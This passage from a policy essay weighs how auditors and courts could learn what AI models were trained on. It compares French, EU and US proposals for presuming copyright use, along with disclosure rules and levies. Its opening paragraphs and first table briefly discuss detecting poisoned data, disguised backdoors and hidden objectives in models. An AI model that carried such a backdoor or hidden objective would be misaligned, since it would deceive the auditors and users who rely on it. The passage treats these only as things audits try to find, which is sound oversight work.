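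Software can process trillions of tokens, which answers the other common objection, that nobody can read that much data. Developers already run filters over all of their data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. At the same rate, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take a little over two weeks, which is little computation compared with training a leading model. Size is a bigger obstacle when the auditor doesn't know what to search for, as with a well-disguised backdoor.

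Someone could also argue that auditors should ask for other things first. Goyal and colleagues compared the value of more queries, more computing power and deeper access to a model. Extra queries and computing helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but deeper access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer. They didn't test access to training data, and the Anthropic experiment didn't separate the effect of data access from that of access to the weights. The case for giving auditors the data therefore rests less on measured results than on the fact that some questions, such as what a filter removed, are about the data itself.

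A rule that gave every auditor a full copy of the training data would create risks that many audits don't justify. A more sensible rule would require developers to keep complete records, including which models generated their synthetic data, and to run searches chosen and supervised by the auditor. Auditors could then inspect the full data only when the searches or the model's behaviour gave cause for concern.

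| Question | Public summary | Testing from outside | Confidential documentation | Supervised access to data and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on the test questions? | No | Often for exact copies, less often for reworded ones | Only if the developer checked | Yes, by searching for wording and meaning |
| Did the developer remove dangerous material? | Seldom | Shows what the model can do, not what the developer removed | Describes the filter | Largely, but small amounts could remain |
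| Did someone poison the data? | No | Only if the tester finds the trigger | Describes sources and checks | Crude attacks yes, subtle ones perhaps not |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | No | Sometimes | Unlikely | Best chance, but no guarantee |
| Did it inherit traits from another model? | Names some of the models that generated data | Only if the tester thinks to look for the trait | May show which models generated data | Possibly, with the base model and several of the teacher's datasets |

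## Legal presumptions and the arguments over who should carry the burden

A publisher can win a lawsuit without seeing the developer's records if the law requires the judge to assume that the developer used the publisher's articles. Lawmakers in France, the European Parliament and the US Congress have each proposed a rebuttable presumption of this kind. The proposals differ mainly in what must be shown before the presumption applies. Under the French bill, it applies when a clue makes use of the work plausible. Under the European Parliament's proposal, it applies when a developer fails to disclose its training data, and under the American bill, when a developer refuses to answer a subpoena.

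### A clue that makes use plausible

Laure Darcos and five other French senators introduced a bill in December 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on April 8, 2026. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would require courts in civil cases to presume that a company had used a protected work once a clue made that use plausible. The clue could relate to how the company developed or deployed its AI system, or to what the system produced. The presumption would cover both developers and companies that build products on someone else's model. A company could rebut it by proving that it had not used the work.

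The bill doesn't define "clue". The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an advisory opinion on the legislation that France's highest administrative court gave on March 19, gives as examples a system's answers, expert reports, scientific papers, a developer's public statements and facts that emerge from lawsuits abroad. One clue is enough, so a novelist in Lyon could rely on the American court orders that describe which pirate libraries Meta and Anthropic downloaded.

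Emmanuel Maurel, the deputy responsible for the bill in the National Assembly's culture committee, would go further. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026), he suggests that output "in the style of" an artist could trigger the presumption, and mentions the images imitating Japan's Studio Ghibli that spread online in March 2025. A similar style is much weaker evidence than a long passage of matching text. A model can learn a style from imitators, and output that imitates a newspaper's tone is no sign that the developer trained on any particular article.

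French judges can already infer one fact from others, but under article 1382 of the Civil Code the supporting facts must be serious, precise and consistent with one another. The Darcos bill would lower that standard to a single clue. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed requiring several serious and consistent clues. That test would have been close to the ordinary rule, so the bill would have changed little.

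Whether the publisher with 500 articles can use the presumption depends largely on what "plausible" means. Suppose its server logs show that a developer's crawler copied the whole archive. If filters kept one page in eighty, as they did for Olmo 3, the chance that a given article reached the training data is about 1 percent. A judge who takes "plausible" to mean "more likely than not" would not accept the logs as a clue, and a publisher with evidence strong enough to meet that standard would hardly need the presumption. If the judge takes it to mean "possible", the logs would be enough, so almost any website owner could trigger the presumption.

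If each of the archive's 500 articles had an independent one-in-eighty chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 99.8 percent, though only about six would get through on average. The bill's presumption applies to each work. A judge who applied it to the whole archive based on the logs could make the developer answer for about 494 articles it never trained on.

### What the Conseil d'État decided

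The Conseil d'Etat found no obstacle to the bill in the constitution or European law. It reasoned that the bill changes only how a claimant proves a fact in court, which EU law generally leaves to each country. It also found that the bill would make the two sides more equal, because only the company has the information about what its model was trained on.

The presumption covers only whether a work was used, so if a developer fails to rebut it, the judge must still decide whether the use was lawful. EU law allows text and data mining, which means copying works for automated analysis, if the copier has lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Developers rely on this exception for training. A publisher that never opted out could therefore lose its case even after establishing that a developer used its work.

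Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC8*, proposed limiting the presumption to rightsholders who had opted out. This would have prevented some pointless lawsuits, but it would also have excluded authors whose books a developer took from a pirate library. Those authors don't need to have opted out, because the exception requires lawful access.

*Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026), another of his amendments, would have deleted the bill's only article. It borrows arguments from France's national bar council, including that EU law already harmonises the field. The Conseil d'État's answer was that the bill doesn't change the substance of that law. It cited a 2017 vaccine case in which the EU's highest court confirmed that national law governs how courts weigh evidence. But the same judgment ruled out automatically presuming that a vaccine had caused an illness whenever certain facts were present.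 A developer could raise that point against the Darcos bill, although the judgment interpreted a different directive and the bill would still leave a judge to decide whether a clue made it plausible that a work had been used. The Conseil d'État's opinion doesn't bind the EU court.

The bill nominally has majority support but has run out of parliamentary time twice. The Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on June 2, but deputies did not reach it on the day set aside for it that month (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale*). The Socialist group put it on the agenda for November 19. The committee adopted a compromise amendment the day before (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). Deputies from the far-right National Rally then filed a series of changes to it. Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, describes these as an attempt to slow the bill down, following similar efforts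 by President Macron's party.

The Assembly again ran out of time before reaching the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026). Maurel had warned in June that only an unchanged text was likely to become law before Parliament breaks for the 2027 presidential election. Any compromise would have to go back to the Senate.

### A failure to disclose

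In its resolution of March 10, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament calls on the European Commission to propose an EU-wide presumption. Members passed the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). It has no legal force, and only the Commission can propose the law.

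Under the Parliament's plan, courts would presume that a developer had used protected works if it had not fully met its transparency duties. These duties would go far beyond the current public summary, requiring developers to publish an itemised list of every protected work they trained on and keep detailed records of their crawling. The presumption would also cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question. A developer that lost would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs.

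This would be the easiest rule for the small publisher to use, because the publisher would need no logs, matching output or statistical test. It could point out that the summary for GPT-6 Astra lists no individual works, and the court would presume that OpenAI had used the publisher's articles.

The plan's main weakness is that a missing list shows that the developer broke a rule, but doesn't make it any more likely that the developer used one publisher's articles than another's. The presumption would work as a penalty that pushes developers to publish their lists, and a penalty can be justified even if the presumed fact is often false. But the Commission would have to limit the presumption, at least by excluding works that were never online or that appeared after the developer had finished collecting data.

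Developers could avoid the presumption only by producing the list, which would be enormous because copyright arises automatically and so covers most web pages with any original writing. For Olmo 3, the list could have up to 3.15 billion entries. Nobody could read all of it, but people could search it, as they can already search Olmo's published data. Parliament says the names of the works used are not trade secrets, which xAI disputes in its case against California. Parliament also suggests an alternative in which developers would give the information to the EU's intellectual property office, which would notify rightsholders.

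Some French deputies wanted to link the Darcos bill to disclosure too. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have removed the presumption for any developer that met its transparency duties under article 53 of the AI Act, but the committee rejected it. Those duties don't include naming individual works, so a developer could have avoided the presumption without telling authors whether it had used their work. Such an exemption makes sense only if the required disclosure shows whether a particular work was used.

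### A refusal to answer

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch of Vermont reintroduced in July 2025, would give American copyright owners a way to ask, before suing, whether a developer trained on their works. An owner would declare under oath a good-faith belief that the developer had done so. A court clerk would then issue a subpoena for copies of the works used or records that identify them. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the owner's work.

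The publisher of the 500 articles could use this procedure before it had enough evidence for a complaint. It would get either the records or, if the company refused, the presumption. A refusal would also be some evidence against the company, because a company whose records would clear it has good reason to hand them over.

If the developer replied that its records contained none of the articles, that would count as compliance and there would be no presumption. The publisher would still need a lawsuit to test whether the search had been thorough. The developer might have searched only for exact copies, for example.

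Developers can fairly object that a good-faith belief is a very low standard and that they could receive millions of requests. The publishers suing OpenAI assert claims over 10.8 million works. Answering each request by hand would be extremely expensive, but a searchable index would let a developer handle them in bulk.

*Amendement N°AC5* (Ludmann, 2026), a similar French proposal, would have let an author request information from a company whose system produced work close enough to the author's style to confuse the public. If the company refused or did not reply within 60 days, a presumption would have applied. The publisher would probably not have qualified, because few readers could identify a small website by its style.

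### Process patents and defective products

Patent law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose a company patents a cheaper way to make a drug ingredient, and a rival starts selling the same ingredient. The patent owner can buy and test the rival's product but can't see inside its factory.

Article 34 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, requires countries to presume, in at least one of two situations, that a rival making the same product used the patented process. Either the product is new, or the rival probably used the process and the patent owner has made reasonable efforts to find out but failed. Under Article 34, courts must also take account of the rival's legitimate interest in protecting its manufacturing secrets. American law uses a version of the second test, in section 295 of the Patent Act.

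Supporters of a presumption for training data can point out that a developer's data is as hard for outsiders to see as the process inside a factory. But an identical product is fairly good evidence of an identical process, especially if nobody knows another way to make it. A chatbot's ability to discuss the subjects of the publisher's articles is weaker evidence that it was trained on the articles, because it could have learned about those subjects from thousands of other sources.

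The American test fits training data better than the rule for new products. The publisher could show reasonable efforts by checking the developer's public summary, searching its own server logs and writing to the developer. The publisher would then have to show a substantial likelihood that the developer had trained on the articles. Logs alone probably wouldn't be enough, but logs and a long matching passage might be.

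The EU's new Product Liability Directive has disclosure and presumption rules that courts can apply to AI. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

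The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

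The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. Parents whose child suffered a psychological injury after using a chatbot could ask for training records if the records were relevant to whether the chatbot was defective. The publisher can't use the directive because it doesn't cover lost licence fees.

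| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | What the court presumes | Result for the 500-article publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcos bill | Passed by the French Senate, waiting in the Assembly | A clue that makes use plausible | The company used the work | Likely to succeed with a long matching passage, uncertain with logs alone |
| European Parliament's proposal | Non-binding resolution | The developer has not fully met its transparency duties | The developer used protected works | Succeeds without evidence about its own articles |
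| TRAIN Act | Bill in the US Congress | The developer fails to comply with a subpoena | The developer copied the work | Gets an answer or the presumption, but can't easily check the answer |
| US process-patent rule | In force | Substantial likelihood, plus reasonable efforts that failed | The rival used the patented process | Doesn't apply, but an equivalent would require more than logs |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Several, including failure to disclose evidence | The product was defective, or the defect caused the harm | Doesn't apply to lost licence fees |

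### The case for putting the burden on developers

The argument for making developers prove what they did *not* use has five premises:

1. Developers have the records and authors don't.
2. Tests from outside seldom prove use to the standard a court requires.
3. A developer that didn't use a work can show this without proving an impossible negative.
4. Leaving real use uncompensated does more harm than wrongly holding a developer liable.
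5. Courts can protect trade secrets and small developers.

Each premise has some support, but they don't all justify the same rule.

Few people dispute that developers know far more than authors about what their models were trained on. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in the French law journal *La Semaine Juridique*, argues that secrecy about training data deprives authors of their right to a legal remedy, because they can't enforce rights over uses they can't see.

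A critic could accept all of this and still object that the right remedy is access to the evidence rather than a presumption. If the evidence is on the developer's servers, a judge can order the developer to produce it. The US Supreme Court took roughly this view in *Schaffer*, where the parents already had a right to see the school's records.

The best reply is that a presumption gives developers a reason to keep records that might not otherwise exist. If the claimant always carries the burden, a developer that keeps poor records will win close cases, and careful records may only help its opponents. Maurel makes this point when he says the bill would encourage developers to document their sources.

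Some defendants don't have the training records either. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's model has no way of knowing what that model was trained on, yet the Darcos bill covers it. The Conseil d'État notes that the start-up could bring the model's developer into the case and pass the liability on. That may not help much if the developer is in California or China and the start-up has to pay lawyers to pursue it. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by applying the presumption only to whoever trained the model.

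The second premise holds for most individual works, since even a nearly ideal test caught only about 4 percent of training documents at a 1 percent false-positive rate. But authors have succeeded without such tests, as in *Bartz*, where they relied on the company's own files.

The weakness of the tests is also an argument against using them to trigger a presumption. If a positive result raises the chance that a work was used from about 1 percent to less than 5 percent, a judge has little reason to presume that the developer used it, but may still have enough reason to make the developer search its records. The weakness of the tests is therefore a much better argument for shifting the burden of production than for shifting the burden of persuasion.

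Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the Darcos bill would require developers to prove that they did not use a work, and that this is impossible. Developers told Maurel much the same, asking how they could identify one item among billions. He answered that companies in other industries are responsible for tracing what they use.

A developer that denies training on a particular text has to show that a finite set of files doesn't contain it. That is a narrower claim than the negatives that are impossible to prove, and the developer has to persuade a judge, not establish mathematical certainty. Storing an index of every 40-word passage in Olmo 3's pretraining data would cost around $3,800 a month, at two cents per gigabyte.

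The objection is stronger for material that a search for matching words would miss, such as paraphrases and synthetic text from another company's model. A judge may also distrust the records, because researchers have shown that developers could forge training logs. The bill also doesn't define "used", so a developer that proved it never trained on an article could still face the argument that it used the article indirectly, by training on a summary. Lawmakers who want developers to prove they didn't use a work should define what counts as use.

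A presumption could be unfair to developers of older models. The Darcos bill would apply to lawsuits already under way, so a company might have to disprove that it used a work in a model it trained years before it was told to keep records. The AI Act lets developers leave gaps in their training-data summaries for older models if they explain why. A presumption could make a similar allowance, but developers would then have an incentive to claim that they had lost old records.

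**Which mistake is worse.** Suppose that after all the evidence, the probability that the developer used a work is p. Let U be the harm of leaving real use uncompensated, and W the harm of making a developer pay for a work it didn't use. Finding the developer liable does less expected harm when:

p × U > (1 − p) × W

If the two harms are equal, the developer should lose only when p is above 50 percent, which is the ordinary civil standard. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer should lose when U is even slightly larger than W. But if the only evidence is a crawler log and p is one in eighty, U would have to be more than 79 times as large as W for the developer to lose, and more than 19 times as large if p were 5 percent. The fourth premise can therefore justify deciding close cases against developers, but it can't easily justify a presumption triggered by very weak evidence.

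It is hard to say whether U is larger than W. An unpaid licence fee moves money from an author to a developer, and a wrongful judgment moves it the other way. The larger harms to society come from how people respond, such as by writing less or releasing fewer models. Maurel cites figures from Deezer, a French music-streaming service, where AI-generated songs make up nearly half of daily uploads but only 1 to 3 percent of listening. These figures show how quickly synthetic work can spread, but they don't measure how much musicians lose when they can't prove that a developer trained on their songs.

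The bill's opponents offer no better evidence. Digital industry groups warn that some AI models could leave France if it passes, but Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they gave no examples.

W also depends on the remedy, so the same presumption would be much harsher in an American court than in a French one. French damages are meant to reflect what the claimant lost or the infringer gained, which for 500 articles might be a few thousand euros. In the US, a copyright owner who registered each article separately and in time could claim at least $750 per infringed work, or $375,000 for all 500.

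A presumption could also make innocent developers pay. If disproving a claim costs €20,000 and the publisher will settle for €5,000, a sensible company settles whether or not it used the articles. Developers told Maurel that the bill would create a "premium" for litigation and overload the courts. He replied that lawsuits are expensive for authors too, and that developers would choose to buy licences before anyone sued. That may well be true, but developers that hadn't used the work would also be under pressure to buy a licence. An index would help, because a company that had built one could answer further claims at little cost.

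The Conseil d'État expects courts to use neutral experts who can examine a company's data without exposing its trade secrets. Midjourney's agreement with the film studios shows that even competitors' lawyers and experts can get access under controlled conditions, though the agreement took months to negotiate.

The concern about smaller companies is harder to dismiss. Mistral, the leading French developer, opposes the bill, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, cites technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the French news site Next. AFNUM, a trade association for the digital industry, wants the two sides to negotiate instead of going to court. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that Mistral and AFNUM were still fighting the bill in November.

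It is reasonable to argue that the bill would burden French developers more than large American ones. According to the Conseil d'État, the bill would cover harm in France wherever the developer is based. But an American company could stop offering a model in France and lose a small part of its revenue, while Mistral can't leave its home market so easily. Large companies can also spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over far more customers.

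However, some of the smallest companies are among those that could rebut the presumption most easily. Pleias and the makers of Apertus publish their training data, so they could answer a claim by searching it. Lawmakers could also give small developers more time, or cap what they have to spend on searches. These measures would help a start-up more than Mistral, which has also signed a licence with the news agency Agence France-Presse.

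The French government has already tried negotiation. The talks it opened between rightsholders and developers in June 2025 ended without an agreement, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. Developers have little reason to pay for works when the owners can't prove that developers used them.

Both sides have money at stake. Mistral would be an obvious defendant, and member companies finance AFNUM's work. Collecting societies such as Sacem, which manages music rights in France, would collect new licence fees if developers had to negotiate. Neither side is a neutral source on what the bill would cost, though their interests don't make their arguments wrong.

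### Leaving the burden on the claimant

The main alternative is to keep the ordinary rule and make it easier for claimants to get evidence. This avoids the risk of presuming something false, and nobody has to pay for a work without proof that it was used. Prisca Thevenot, whose amendment would have raised the threshold for the presumption in the Darcos bill, told the Assembly committee that lawmakers should not systematically presume wrongdoing by companies that innovate.

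European law already gives claimants some of the tools they need to obtain evidence. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights lets a claimant ask a court to order the other side to disclose evidence it holds, if the claimant has identified that evidence and presented what is reasonably available. French courts can also order an investigation before a lawsuit begins if the claimant has a legitimate reason to preserve or establish proof.

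These rules would serve a large publisher better than a small one. The publisher with 500 articles would have to persuade a judge that it had more than a suspicion, then pay an expert to search a very large dataset. If the developer's records were incomplete, the publisher would lose. Stronger disclosure orders would help a publisher in Like Company's position only if judges granted them on thin initial evidence.

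### Splitting the burden

Lawmakers could also divide the burden between the two sides. A court would take three steps:

1. The publisher shows facts that make use plausible, such as crawler logs, a matching passage or the presence of its work in a collection the developer is known to have used.
2. The developer produces its records and searches them under the supervision of a neutral expert.
3. If the records are reasonably complete, the publisher still has to prove its case. If the developer refuses, or has no good reason for the gaps in its records, the burden of persuasion moves to the developer.

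This approach resembles the Product Liability Directive, under which a defendant facing a plausible claim can be ordered to disclose evidence, and the court presumes against it if it doesn't. A publisher could use weak evidence to get an answer from the developer without the court treating that evidence as proof. The developer could clear itself with good records but would bear the risk if its records were poor.

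The Darcos bill could work in much the same way, depending on how judges read it. Suppose the publisher has logs and a short matching passage, while the developer's search finds nothing but doesn't cover its synthetic data. The judge thinks it exactly as likely as not that the developer used the publisher's work. Under the bill's wording, the developer loses because it hasn't proved the contrary. But the Conseil d'État says the presumption wouldn't place the burden absolutely on either side, and that the judge would weigh all the evidence and could order further investigation. On that reading, the result is less certain. Under the split rule, the result would depend on whether the developer had a good reason for failing to record where its synthetic data came from.

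Under the split rule, the parties would also have to argue in court over which gaps in the records are excusable. Lawmakers could shorten that argument by listing the records a developer must keep, including the sources and prompts for synthetic text. The rule would still require a lawsuit, although a subpoena like the one in the TRAIN Act could settle many cases earlier.

Of the options that depend on proof, this one fits the evidence best. Developers control the records and outside tests are weak, which justifies making developers search and produce their data, but not holding a developer liable because its crawler once visited a website. The case for shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer becomes strong only when the developer is responsible for missing records.

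### A levy

With a levy, nobody would have to prove that a developer used a particular work. Developers would pay a tax or a share of their revenue into a fund for authors and publishers. According to Le Fil IA, Mensch prefers a tax to the presumption. France has had a similar levy for private copying since 1985. Buyers of recording media and devices pay a small charge, and nobody has to prove which songs they copied.

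Under a levy, developers would know the cost in advance, and authors would not need lawyers or statistical tests. The publisher with 500 articles might receive some money even if it could never prove that a developer used its archive. A levy also suits works of such small individual value that investigating their use would cost more than the licence.

But someone would have to decide how to divide the fund. If it raised €100 million a year and paid equally for each of a billion web pages, the publisher's 500 articles would earn €50 a year. Paying more for works that developers used more would be fairer, but it would require the information about training data that the levy was meant to make unnecessary. A sample of developers' records might be accurate enough, as surveys are for private copying.

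The European Parliament opposes letting developers buy a general licence for a flat fee. It wants rightsholders to remain free to refuse a licence and to negotiate prices that reflect the value of their work. A levy that replaced lawsuits would take away that freedom. It would also charge the makers of Apertus, or a company that had already licensed all its data, unless the law exempted them. To claim an exemption, they would have to prove what they had trained on.

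A levy also wouldn't help people who care more about finding out what a model was trained on than about money. A share of the fund wouldn't get someone's medical records removed from the training data, and a safety auditor would still need the developer's records.
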